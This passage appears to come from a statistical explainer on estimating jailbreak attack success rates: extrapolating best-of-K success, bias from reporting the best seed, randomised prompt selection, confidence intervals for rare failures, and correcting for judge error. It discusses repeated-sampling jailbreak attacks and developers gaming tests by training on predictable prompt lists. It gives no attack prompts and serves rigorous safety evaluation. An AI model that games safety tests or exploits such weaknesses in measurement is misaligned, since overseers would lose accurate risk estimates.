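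Feng and colleagues assume instead that the rates θ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α puts many prompts close to zero. The expected share of prompts that survive K attempts is then

E[(1 − θ)ᴷ] = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + K) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + K)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large K, this is approximately a constant times K^(−α), so ten times as many attempts multiply the surviving share by 10^(−α).

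The method has three steps.

1. Make n attempts on every prompt and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most probable. This step allows for the fact that a prompt with no successes may still have a positive rate.
3. Start from the observed share of prompts that survived n attempts and multiply it by (n/K)^α.

For example, suppose 40% of prompts have not produced a jailbreak after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. The predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × 0.1^0.4 = 16%, so the predicted best-of-1,000 rate is 84%.

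Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each request to establish the true rates, then predicted the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and they predicted 89.4%, while the obvious method gave 77.2%. Their formula can also be used to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In another case they predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts per request, and the true number was 484.

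With repeated attempts, the spread of success rates across requests can matter more than their average. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with one of the judges, the fitted curves imply one-shot rates of about 27% for one attack and 15% for another. The second attack's successes were spread over more of the requests, so it overtook the first at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

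Feng and colleagues assume that attempts on a prompt are independent and that its success rate stays constant. This assumption fails if the attacker learns from each refusal or the provider blocks suspicious accounts. The extrapolation also depends on the beta curve's shape near zero, where the data are least informative because 100 attempts can barely distinguish a rate of 0.01% from zero. The beta curve passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, and the remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

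A beta curve also has no prompts with a rate of exactly zero, so the predicted best-of-K rate always approaches 100% as K grows. In the example above, it reaches 99% after a million attempts. But if a filter always blocks a fifth of the prompts, the true rate can't exceed 80%. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula with a separate share of unbreakable prompts, but both versions may fit a log of 100 attempts per prompt about equally well. Their tests support predictions at ten times the observed number of attempts, but are little evidence for predictions at 10,000 times that number.

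### Reporting only the best seed

A developer who runs a test under several seeds can also report only the run with the lowest rate. Suppose the true one-shot rate is 5% and each run has 100 prompts. A single run shows a rate of 1% or less with probability 0.037. The lowest of ten independent runs shows 1% or less with probability 1 − 0.963¹⁰, or 0.31. People who publish attacks have an incentive to report the highest run instead, and the highest of ten shows 9% or more with probability 0.48.

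How much this matters depends on how much the model's answers to the same prompt vary between runs. The calculation applies when every prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer. If five of the 100 prompts always produce a harmful answer and the other 95 never do, all ten runs on the same 100 prompts show 5%, and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them.

Publishing the chosen seed lets others reproduce the result, but it doesn't correct for the choice of seed. If seed 7 gave one harmful answer in 100, anyone who reruns those prompts with seed 7 on a deterministic machine will get the same result. But the expected rate is still 5% with other seeds, or with seed 7 on new prompts.

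Unlike a random draw of prompts, this selection changes the likelihood function. Let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities that a single run gives no harmful answers and exactly one. The probability that the lowest of ten runs has exactly one is

(1 − P₀)¹⁰ − (1 − P₀ − P₁)¹⁰,

and this is not a constant multiple of P₁, because P₀ and P₁ both depend on the unknown rate.

The same count can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the run was chosen. One harmful answer in a single run chosen in advance favours a rate of 1% over 5% by a factor of 12. If one is the lowest count in ten runs, it favours 5% over 1% by a factor of more than 24. If the true rate were 1%, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the ten runs had no harmful answers, so a lowest count of one is surprisingly high.

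Likelihoodists and Bayesians have to account for the selection of the best seed, just as frequentists do, because that choice depends on nine other results that the reader never sees. A stopping rule, by contrast, can drop out of the likelihood because it depends only on results in the log. For a frequentist testing a rate of 5%, accounting for the selection raises the p-value from 0.037 to 0.31.

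Publishing all ten runs solves the problem, because the likelihood then includes every result and it no longer matters which run appears in the headline. Naming one seed before the test also works, provided the developer reports that run whatever the result. Otherwise, readers need to know at least how many runs there were and how the developer chose among them. Without that information, a Bayesian would need a prior for the number of hidden runs as well as for the jailbreak rate.

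## Why randomise if the randomisation may later be ignored

Someone who accepts the likelihood principle will leave the probability of the draw out of the analysis, but may still have reason to draw prompts at random, because the principle applies only once the data are in. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses in Natural Sciences* (Stern, 2013) quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking on the once common view that randomisation has no value for Bayesians except perhaps to prevent fraud. The likelihood principle does not imply this view. The usual reasons for randomising differ in strength, but several should persuade a Bayesian too.

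### The tester's own preferences

Adjusting a fair selection by hand can bias an experiment, as happened in a 1930 nutrition study in Lanarkshire, Scotland. Schools gave 10,000 children three quarters of a pint of milk a day for four months and compared their growth with that of 10,000 others. Kadane and Seidenfeld (1996), in *Statistical Issues in the Analysis of Data Gathered in the New Designs*, describe how teachers picked the groups by ballot or alphabetically, but could swap children if a group seemed to have too many well-fed or ill-nourished children. At the start, the children without milk were about three months ahead in weight and four months ahead in height, probably because teachers had moved poorer children into the milk group out of kindness. The schools weighed everyone in indoor clothes, in February and again in June. Better-off children probably had heavier winter clothes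 to leave off by June, so they seemed to gain less weight, and the study overestimated the benefit of milk.

A tester who draws 100 prompts and then replaces a few that look unrealistic takes the same risk. The previous pool has 900 ordinary prompts, of which 1% succeed, and 100 hard ones, of which 40% succeed. A random draw of 100 contains ten hard prompts on average and has an expected success rate of 4.9%. If the draw contains ten hard prompts and the tester replaces five of them with ordinary ones, the expected rate falls to just under 3%, and a reader can't detect the swap from a log of prompts and labels.

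Such biases tend to favour the experimenter. Senn (1994), in *Fisher's Game with the Devil*, cites Chalmers and colleagues' comparison of medical trials. In the non-randomised trials, patients in the experimental group had, on average, better prospects from the start.

### A developer who can predict the list

Senn's title comes from a 1938 letter in which Ronald Fisher, the main early advocate of randomised experiments, imagined the Devil choosing the yields of the plots in a field trial. In Senn's version, an experimenter gives one asthma patient a drug on four occasions and a placebo on four others. The drug has no effect. The Devil plays the doctor and can write down any eight readings, but he does not know which treatment the patient received each time.

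If the experimenter tosses a coin to choose between a sequence of drug and placebo and the same sequence with the two swapped, the Devil can write high readings wherever one of the sequences has the drug. The drug then looks perfect half the time. If the experimenter chooses at random among all 70 possible sequences, the chance of a perfect-looking result falls to 1 in 70. But an ordinary t-test, which assumes normally distributed readings, can still mislead. In Senn's example, it gives a one-sided p-value of about 1 in 400,000 when the Devil guesses the sequence correctly. The experimenter wins only by reporting 1 in 70, the probability that comes from the random choice itself. Even this does not help if the aim is to show that two treatments work equally well, because the Devil can write nearly the same reading every time.

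Drawing prompts at random can stop a developer from lowering the score by training on the prompts that will be tested. Basu doubted that a scientist is playing anything like poker against Mother Nature, which is fair for crop experiments, but a jailbreak tester may face a developer who wants a low score and knows a good deal about the test. Suppose 100 prompts in a pool of 1,000 succeed, and ten of them are on a predictable test list of 100. A developer who trains the model to refuse those ten will score 0% on the list, although the pool's rate has fallen only from 10% to 9%. If the tester instead draws 100 prompts at random after the developer has submitted the final model, the expected score is 9%, and the chance of seeing no successes is about 1 in 21,000. The random draw gives no protection if the developer has tuned the model on the whole pool.

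A secret, hand-picked list also gives some protection. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley thought that a "haphazard arrangement" was enough for Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, in which a woman had to identify the four cups out of eight that had the milk poured first. Senn objects that this works only if the other party can't guess the experimenter's habits. If all 70 possible orders of the cups are equally likely, she has a 1 in 70 chance of identifying every cup by guessing. If she correctly suspects that each successive pair has one cup of each kind, her chance rises to 1 in 16. A developer who has seen a tester's earlier lists could exploit the tester's habits in the same way.

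### Features that nobody recorded

A random draw makes the sample resemble the pool on average, even in features that nobody recorded, but a particular draw can differ from it substantially. In the two-group pool, a random draw of 100 prompts contains five or fewer hard ones about 5% of the time, and the tester will not notice if nobody has classified the prompts.

*Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (Senn, 2012) argues that a valid inference requires only the right probabilities for imbalance on such features, not balance itself. Suppose two people bet on whether a red die and a black die will total 10. The probability is 1/12. If someone rolls the red die first and hides the result, 1/12 is still the right probability to use. If both people can see the red die, the right probability is 0 after a 1, 2 or 3, and 1/6 after a 4, 5 or 6.

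An unrecorded feature of the prompts is like the hidden die. The standard error for a random sample of 100 prompts from the two-group pool is 2.0 percentage points, which already allows for samples with too many or too few hard prompts. A larger sample will usually be better balanced, but its interval is also narrower, so smaller imbalances matter.

The philosopher John Worrall objected that randomisation is likely to leave some features unbalanced, because there are indefinitely many of them. Senn answers that these features matter only through their combined effect on the outcomes, which the analysis measures. Yes-or-no labels limit that effect, so the design-based standard error has a maximum no matter how many hidden features the prompts have.

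### Insurance against a wrong model

The statistician Oscar Kempthorne may have given the best answer to the challenge. In a 1977 passage that Stern quotes, he calls it empty to say that an assumed model makes randomisation unnecessary, because one purpose of randomisation is to "insure" against the model's inadequacies. In the earlier example, both testers wrongly assumed that every prompt had the same rate, but only the one who drew prompts at random came close to the pool's true rate.

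Drawing prompts at random protects analyses whose estimates stay close to the sample's jailbreak rate, or to a suitably weighted version of it. But it does not protect against every wrong model. With one answer per prompt, for example, giving each prompt its own uniform prior badly overstates a low jailbreak rate even if the tester drew the prompts at random.

Andrew Gelman and co-authors, in a textbook that Stern also quotes, reject the idea that the method of collecting data makes no difference to a Bayesian once the model and the observed values are fixed. They call it a "misplaced appeal to the likelihood principle", because a full description of the data includes how they arose. Their objection is compatible with the principle, which applies to the likelihood of the whole log, including the selection. The selection can be left out of the analysis only if the design is ignorable, and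 a random draw is a simple way to make it ignorable.

### What a Bayesian gains and pays

Kadane and Seidenfeld work this out for clinical trials. Let Xⱼ be the recorded features of patient j, Tⱼ the treatment, Oⱼ the outcome, and θ the unknown quantities that determine the outcomes. The likelihood is the product, over all patients, of

P(Oⱼ | Tⱼ, Xⱼ, θ) × P(Tⱼ | Xⱼ, earlier data) × P(Xⱼ | earlier data).

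The second factor does not contain θ if the experimenters assign treatments by a known rule, random or not, based only on recorded information. The third factor does not contain θ if earlier results do not influence which kinds of patients join. Under these conditions only the first factor matters, and a Bayesian can do without randomisation.

Without randomisation, the analyst must include in the model every feature that the selection rule used, such as a prompt's topic or length. A tester who draws prompts with equal probability uses no features, so readers who disagree about which features matter can all start from the same log. But a simple random draw can waste trials, as in the two-group pool, where an equal split between the groups gives a more precise estimate. In medicine, full randomisation may also require giving some patients treatments that are ethically unacceptable for them,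 which is why Kadane and Seidenfeld looked for alternatives.

They also explain why a known rule helps when someone suspects bias. If the Lanarkshire teachers had followed one, the researchers could have answered a sceptic by pointing to the recorded features that determined who got milk. Although Basu thought the randomisation should play no part in the analysis, he advised scientists to randomise and to have the act "witnessed and notarized", so that nobody could accuse them of doctoring their data.

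### Fisher's randomisation test

Fisher went further and used the random assignment as the only source of probability in a test. In 1935 he illustrated this with Charles Darwin's experiment on 15 pairs of plants, each pair containing one self-fertilised and one cross-fertilised plant. According to *The origin of randomization*, the differences within the pairs added up to 314, and Fisher counted how many of the 2¹⁵ ways of assigning plus and minus signs to them gave a total at least that large. The two-sided p-value was 0.053, very close to the result of a t-test.

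The same method can compare two defences against jailbreaks, A and B. Suppose a tester has 20 pairs of closely matched requests. For each pair, the tester flips a fair coin to choose which request goes to the model with defence A, and sends the other to the model with defence B.

1. Assume that the choice of defence makes no difference, so each request would have received the same label with either one.
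2. Set aside the pairs in which both answers are harmful or both are harmless, since the coin could not have affected the comparison there. Suppose this leaves eight pairs with one harmful answer each.
3. In each of these eight pairs, the coin alone decided whether the harmful answer counted against A or B. There are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns.
4. Suppose seven of the eight pairs favour A. Eight patterns have exactly seven pairs favouring A, and one has all eight, which makes nine. Another nine are equally lopsided in favour of B. The two-sided p-value is 18/256, or 0.07.

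If the model's answers vary from run to run, the test is still valid as long as the runs are independent and, under the hypothesis, each request is equally likely to get a harmful answer with either defence. The tester does not have to assume anything about how success rates vary across requests. Poor matching does not invalidate the test, but it makes a real difference between the defences harder to detect.

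However, the conclusion concerns only these 40 requests and the hypothesis that the choice of defence makes no difference to any of them. Neyman objected in 1935 that it may be more important to ask whether the average effect is zero. Fisher replied that this might be so, but that the test was for a different question.

### Basu's objection and the replies

In 1980 Basu concluded that Fisher's test is "not logically viable". The paper, which DasGupta reprints with the published comments, argues this through an imaginary conversation. A scientist has tried a new diet on 15 pairs of animals, and in every pair the animal on the new diet gained more weight. A statistician reports a significance level of 1/2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. Then the scientist admits tossing a coin only once, to decide which of two carefully balanced groups would get the new diet. The statistician now says the significance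 level is 1/2 and the data are not significant.

The comparison of the two defences has the same problem. In every case in the table, seven of eight pairs favour A, and only the method of assignment differs. The biased coin gives defence A to the first-listed request in a pair with probability 1/4.

| Method of assignment | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| A fair coin for each pair | 0.035 |
| The biased coin, if the refused request is listed first in all eight pairs | 0.0004 |
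| The biased coin, if the refused request is listed second in all eight pairs | 0.37 |
| One toss of a fair coin for all pairs together | 0.5 |

Basu's scientist finds it absurd that the order of a list should matter so much. Lindley, in one of the comments, gives an example without a biased coin. Two scientists each have four units, two for a treatment (T) and two for a control (C). One chooses at random among all six possible orders, while the other excludes TTCC and CCTT as badly balanced. Both happen to draw TCTC and get the results 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the treated units lead by 8 to 6 in total. For the first scientist, two of the six orders would give a lead at least that large, so the significance level is 33%. For the second, only one of the four orders would, so the level is 25%. The two scientists used the same order and saw the same results, and their significance levels differ only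 because the first could have drawn TTCC or CCTT.

Basu also argues from the conditionality principle that the analyst should hold the outcome of the coin tosses fixed, because it is an ancillary statistic. The test then has no probabilities left. Welsh, in the commentary *Basu on Randomization Tests* (2011), considers this argument hard to refute without giving up conditional inference altogether.

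Several comments defend the test. David Hinkley argues that a significance level depends on the chosen statistic as well as the data, and that Fisher used randomisation mainly to justify the usual normal-theory analysis. Rubin agrees that the level depends on more than the data, and sees nothing illogical in that. If the p-value is small, then the defences differ, the assignment was not really random, or something unusual happened. A physical coin toss is meant to rule out non-random assignment. Rubin adds that the test is sensible only if the analyst does not condition on random numbers that everyone accepts as unrelated to the outcomes. But Rubin prefers Bayesian methods for harder questions, such as how far the results apply to other units.

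Kempthorne explains why a fair coin matters to someone who judges a method by its error rates. If one assignment has a 99% chance of being selected, the significance level will be 0.99 or more at least 99% of the time, however large the real difference is. For a scientist who has only one toss, Kempthorne finds the result uninformative without well-supported outside information.

The likelihood function helps explain what they disagree about. If the matching is so good that, before the test, neither request in a pair was more likely to produce a harmful answer, an analyst can ignore the coin. Under every method in the table, the result of seven to one is about 11 times as likely if a differing pair has an 80% chance of supporting A as it is if the chance is 50%.

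With only one toss, this conclusion depends entirely on the matching. If one set of requests was more dangerous than the other, the toss had an even chance of assigning the more dangerous set to B, and the result would look the same. The p-value of 0.5 correctly describes what the toss can establish, but it does not reflect what the scientist knew about the pairs. Basu's examples show that the p-value does not measure the evidence in the results alone. They do not undermine the test's error guarantee, which holds for any of these methods if the analyst uses the correct probabilities.

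David Lane accepts Basu's logic but still finds a use for randomisation. A significance level of 1/2¹⁵ can express how surprised someone would be by the result if they could not tell the paired animals apart beforehand and thought the diets equally good. Assigning the diets at random helps convince others that the scientist did not exploit a difference between the animals in each pair.

### An unlucky draw

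A random draw can be unrepresentative in a way the tester discovers only later. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts from the two-group pool, and someone then classifies them and finds five hard prompts instead of the expected ten. One of the 95 ordinary prompts and two of the five hard ones succeed, so the raw rate is 3%. The raw rate averages 4.9% over all possible draws, but just under 3% over draws with five hard prompts.

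The red die is now visible, and both sides want to use it. A model-based analyst estimates a separate rate for each group. A design-based analyst can post-stratify, which means weighting each group by its share of the pool after the draw. Both get

0.9 × 1/95 + 0.1 × 2/5 = 4.9%.

This estimate is still valid under design-based reasoning, because the draw is random within each group once the number of prompts from each group is fixed. The unlucky draw did raise its standard error to about 2.3 points, compared with 1.7 if the draw had contained ten hard prompts.

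The adjustment is awkward for an analyst who wants every probability to come from the design. The original argument for the raw rate was that it is right on average over all draws, including mild ones. Post-stratifying applies the conditionality principle by averaging only over draws with five hard prompts. The analyst could also condition on the prompts' topic, language and length, but conditioning on the exact list of 100 leaves only one possible draw, so the design no longer provides useful probabilities. To decide where to stop, the analyst has to judge which features predict harmful answers, which is a kind of modelling.

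This choice also lets a developer try several groupings and report the lowest rate. Senn recommends agreeing in advance on a limited set of features. In clinical trials, the imbalance that randomisation leaves reduces precision, on average, by about as much as losing one patient for each feature in the model. That loss is small for a few features, but a test with only five hard prompts cannot be divided much further.

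Adjustment fails if the sample contains no prompts from one of the groups. A random draw of 20 prompts from this pool contains no hard ones 12% of the time, and such a draw usually produces no jailbreaks. The standard 95% interval is then 0% to 16.8%, and the method keeps its coverage over all draws. But the tester knows that the result gives no information about the hard prompts, which could add anything from 0 to 10 percentage points to the pool's rate. No weighting can narrow that range. A design-based analyst must use the unadjusted interval, run some hard prompts, or rely on a model's assumptions about them. A Bayesian who treats the two groups' rates as unrelated learns nothing about the hard group from the test.

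Jailbreak testers can often avoid the problem, unlike most clinical researchers. Patients join a trial one at a time, so when an imbalance appears it is too late to randomise again. A tester who has the whole pool can sort the prompts into groups and redraw before running any of them, under a rule fixed in advance, such as accepting only draws with 8 to 12 hard prompts. The analysis should then also account for the groups. Fisher compared researchers who forget this to a rainmaker who works in the wet season and measures success against the average for the whole year. Drawing a fixed number of prompts at random from each group is simpler and gives the same protection.

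## Confidence intervals for safety failure rates

Safety reports often call a harmful answer a failure. A tester who draws 100 prompts at random and gets three failures has to turn that count into a confidence interval for the failure rate. Several formulas are in common use, and at low rates they can lead to different conclusions about whether a model meets a safety limit.

### Four intervals for three failures

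The most common formula treats the measured rate as normally distributed. For y failures in n trials, with p̂ = y/n, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For three failures in 100 trials, the 95% Wald interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%. The negative lower limit is impossible but harmless. The upper limit, however, is often too low, because the formula estimates the standard error from the measured rate, so a test that finds few failures by chance also gets a short interval.

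Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, instead uses the standard error that each candidate rate p would imply. It keeps every p for which |p̂ − p| is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96,

which is 1.0% to 8.5%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which three or more failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. The interval here is 0.6% to 8.5%.

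A Bayesian can start with a beta prior, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Multiplying by the likelihood function adds the failures to a and the other trials to b, so the posterior is

Beta(a + y, b + n − y).

With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), the posterior is Beta(4, 98), and its middle 95% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 1/2) gives 0.9% to 7.8%.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 in 100 | Coverage if the true rate is 3% |
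|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.3% to 6.3% | 80% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% | 99% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 1.1% to 8.4% | 97% |
| Credible, Jeffreys prior | 0.9% to 7.8% | 92% |

The normal interval misses a true rate of 3% about one time in five, nearly always because the test produced one failure or none and the whole interval lies below 3%. If the true rate is 1%, coverage falls to 63%. An interval that is too low is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the model look safer than it is.

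Only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true failure rate, and no interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every rate without using an added random number. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but lower at some rates. For example, with 100 trials and a true rate of 0.17%, Wilson's coverage is 84%, because a single failure gives an interval that starts at 0.18%. This error is on the cautious side because it overstates the failure rate.

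A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the failure rate, given the prior and the data, so its coverage is exactly 95% only when averaged over rates drawn from the prior.

The credible intervals are consistent with the likelihood principle, as long as the prior does not depend on the sampling plan. So is a likelihood interval, which contains every rate that makes the observed data at least, say, one eighth as probable as the best-fitting rate does. Here it runs from 0.7% to 7.8%. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are not consistent with the principle as measures of evidence, because their limits depend on results that did not occur. If the tester had planned to stop at the third failure, and it came at trial 100, the exact upper limit would be 7.1% instead of 8.5%. The normal interval would have the same limits under both plans, because they come from the position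 and curvature of the likelihood function's peak, but its claimed 95% coverage still refers to other possible results.

For judges that grade answers on several levels, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the beta prior with a Dirichlet prior, which extends it to more than two categories, and computes credible intervals from a formula in the same way. It also recommends declaring a difference between models only when their intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than an ordinary 5% test. For two independent and equally precise rates, it requires the difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error, rather than 1.96 times.

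### Coverage in small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the coverage of such intervals by simulation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different seeds.

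With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less often than their stated levels, while Wilson's interval and the credible interval with a uniform prior came close to theirs. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all rates from 0 to 1, and only one in 20 of the simulated rates would be below 5%. Jailbreak rates are often in that range, where the normal interval's shortfall is much larger.

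The design also favours the credible interval, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution as the interval's prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the true rates from three narrower distributions while keeping the uniform prior. The credible intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem decreased quickly as the samples grew.

They also simulated questions in related groups. Of the methods they tried with few questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. The usual normal interval did not, with or without clustered standard errors.

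*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports further simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### No failures at all

When a test has no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%, just like the bootstrap interval.

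An exact upper bound is easy to calculate. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which this falls to 5%,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. With 300 independently drawn prompts and one answer each, the bound is 1.0%. With 100 it is 3.0%, and to get below 0.1% a tester needs about 3,000 clean prompts.

Extra answers to the same prompts do not tighten the bound as new prompts would. Suppose a tester draws 30 prompts, runs each with ten seeds, and finds no failures in the 300 answers. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the 95% upper bound on the share of always-failing prompts is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. Without an assumption about how failure rates vary between prompts, 9.5% is also the best bound on the one-shot rate.

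The extra seeds do help rule out failures that are rare on each prompt but spread across many prompts. With one clean answer to each of 30 prompts, the tester cannot rule out that 95% of all prompts fail one time in ten. With ten clean answers to each, the upper bound on that share falls to 15%.

In a Bayesian analysis, the upper bound on p after a clean test can depend heavily on the prior. The table shows the 95% upper credible bound on p before and after 300 clean prompts.

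| Prior | Bound before the test | Bound after 0 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 99.4% | 0.64% |
| Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1% | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.23% |

In the last row, the bound comes almost entirely from the analyst's prior, but a reader who sees only "below 0.23%" might attribute it to the test. Even the Jeffreys prior, which looks neutral, gives a bound a third lower than the uniform prior does, because it puts more weight on rates close to zero. An analyst who starts with a 50% probability that the model never fails, and spreads the rest uniformly, is 99.7% sure after a clean test that it never fails, so the 95% bound is exactly zero, the same as the bootstrap's. The likelihood principle does not rule out any of these priors, so a Bayesian report of a clean test should show the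 bound for several of them.

### Prompts with repeated answers

If a tester has several answers to each prompt, the analysis should allow for differences between prompts. Longjohn and colleagues do this by giving each prompt a separate beta prior. For their refusal test, they chose Beta(1/2, 1/2) because they expected the model to refuse a given prompt either almost always or almost never.

Ten answers per prompt are too few to identify prompts that the model refuses more than 95% of the time. If the model refuses a prompt ten times out of ten, the posterior probability that its refusal rate is above 95% is only about 70%. With 50 refusals out of 50, the probability is 98%. Longjohn and colleagues also tried choosing the next prompt adaptively to reduce uncertainty faster. In their refusal test, this was not clearly better than cycling through the prompts in order, probably because the model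 refused most of them nearly every time.

Giving each prompt its own prior can distort the average failure rate even with several answers per prompt. Suppose a model is given 100 prompts ten times each and refuses every time. With a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for each prompt, each estimated failure rate is 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and the 95% credible interval for the average runs from 3.4% to 5.8%. The interval excludes a failure rate of 3% despite 1,000 refusals in 1,000 attempts, because each prior adds half an imaginary failure, for a total of 50.

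A hierarchical model solves this by estimating the prior from the data. One common version has three levels.

1. The population has a mean failure rate μ and a concentration κ, which measures how similar the prompts are. Both have priors of their own.
2. Each prompt's rate θᵢ comes from Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ).
3. The number of failures on prompt i, out of S attempts, is binomial with rate θᵢ.

If prompt i fails rᵢ times, its estimated rate for given μ and κ is

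(κμ + rᵢ) / (κ + S).

A prompt's estimated failure rate lies between its own observed failure share and the population mean μ. For example, a prompt might fail once in five attempts when μ is 3%. If prompts differ a lot (κ = 2), the estimate is 15%, close to the observed 20%. If they are very similar (κ = 50), the estimate is 4.5%, because the one failure was probably bad luck.

With one answer per prompt, κ drops out of the likelihood and the model reduces to the simple binomial model. Three failures in 100 with a uniform prior on μ then give the same interval as before, 1.1% to 8.4%. Separate uniform priors for each prompt would instead give an average failure rate of 34%.

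A test without failures can't show whether failures cluster on particular prompts, so the upper bound on the failure rate depends on the analyst's prior on κ. For 30 prompts with ten clean answers each, a uniform prior on μ gives a 95% bound of 1.0% if all prompts have the same failure rate, 3.4% if κ is 1, and 9.2% if every prompt either always fails or never does.

Further levels can represent harm categories, attack methods or whole models. HiBayES, a 2025 framework for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations, supports such models. Pilditch used it to check whether stopping evaluations early had changed their conclusions. In each evaluation setting, the main analysis compared every question's average score in the full run with its average in the shortened run. Another level then pooled the settings, so estimates for those with too little data for a clear answer could also draw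 on data from the others.

If a statistical model borrows strength by treating ten categories of harm as interchangeable, it will pull a high failure rate estimate for one category towards the low rates of the other nine. This makes sense when the high rate rests on two or three prompts, but it can hide a real weakness. A report should therefore give each category's raw counts next to the pooled estimate.

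### Errors by the judge

All these intervals treat the judge's labels as correct. When they are not, more prompts just produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. Let t be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. If the true rate is α, then

expected measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α).

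Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that t and f are 76% and 16% for the first system but 90% and 30% for the second. If the second system were safer, with a true rate of 45%, its expected measured rate would still be 57%, so it would look worse than the first. Nguyen and colleagues similarly point out that a judge whose error rates differ between two attacks can reverse their ranking.

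If t and f are known, solving the equation for α gives a corrected rate,

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

For the two systems, this is 0.30/0.60 in both cases, or 50%.

The correction adds uncertainty. Dividing by t − f magnifies the sampling error, and t and f are themselves estimates. If the three quantities have independent errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(measured rate) + α² Var(t) + (1 − α)² Var(f)] / (t − f)².

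When failures are rare, the judge's false-positive rate matters most. Suppose the judge flagged 3 of 100 answers as failures. In a check against human labels, it caught 90 of 100 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 harmless ones. The corrected rate is (3% − 2%)/(90% − 2%), or 1.1%. Its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, up from 1.7 without the correction. Testing 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would only halve the standard error, to 1.1 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from having only 200 labeled harmless answers, so the tester would do better to label more of them.

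In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 answers. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Recall is the true-positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The last column follows from Gao's figures, which also imply that the humans labelled about 45% of the answers harmful.

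| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers would have an attack success rate of anywhere from 3% to 53%. Gao did not tune the instructions for the three prompted judges, so better wording might have raised their recall.

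Gao recommends multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false positives but leaves out the harmful answers the judge missed. The full correction also divides by recall, which makes little difference for the classifier but multiplies the Qwen2.5-7B figure by almost six.

More seriously, precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so a precision measured on one set may be wrong for another. Gao's data give the classifier a false-positive rate of about 16%. On a model with a true failure rate of 3%, it would report about 18%, and multiplying by the precision of 0.835 would reduce that only to 15%. The correction with t and f gives the right answer of 3%, provided that those two rates are the same on both sets.

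A judge's error rates on human-labelled answers may not hold for the answers in the main test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then under 11 attacks. Against human labels, their automated judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, the expected measured rate would be at least 37.9%, even for a model that refused everything. But the measured rates were 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, and correcting them for judge error would give impossible rates of −59% and −42%.

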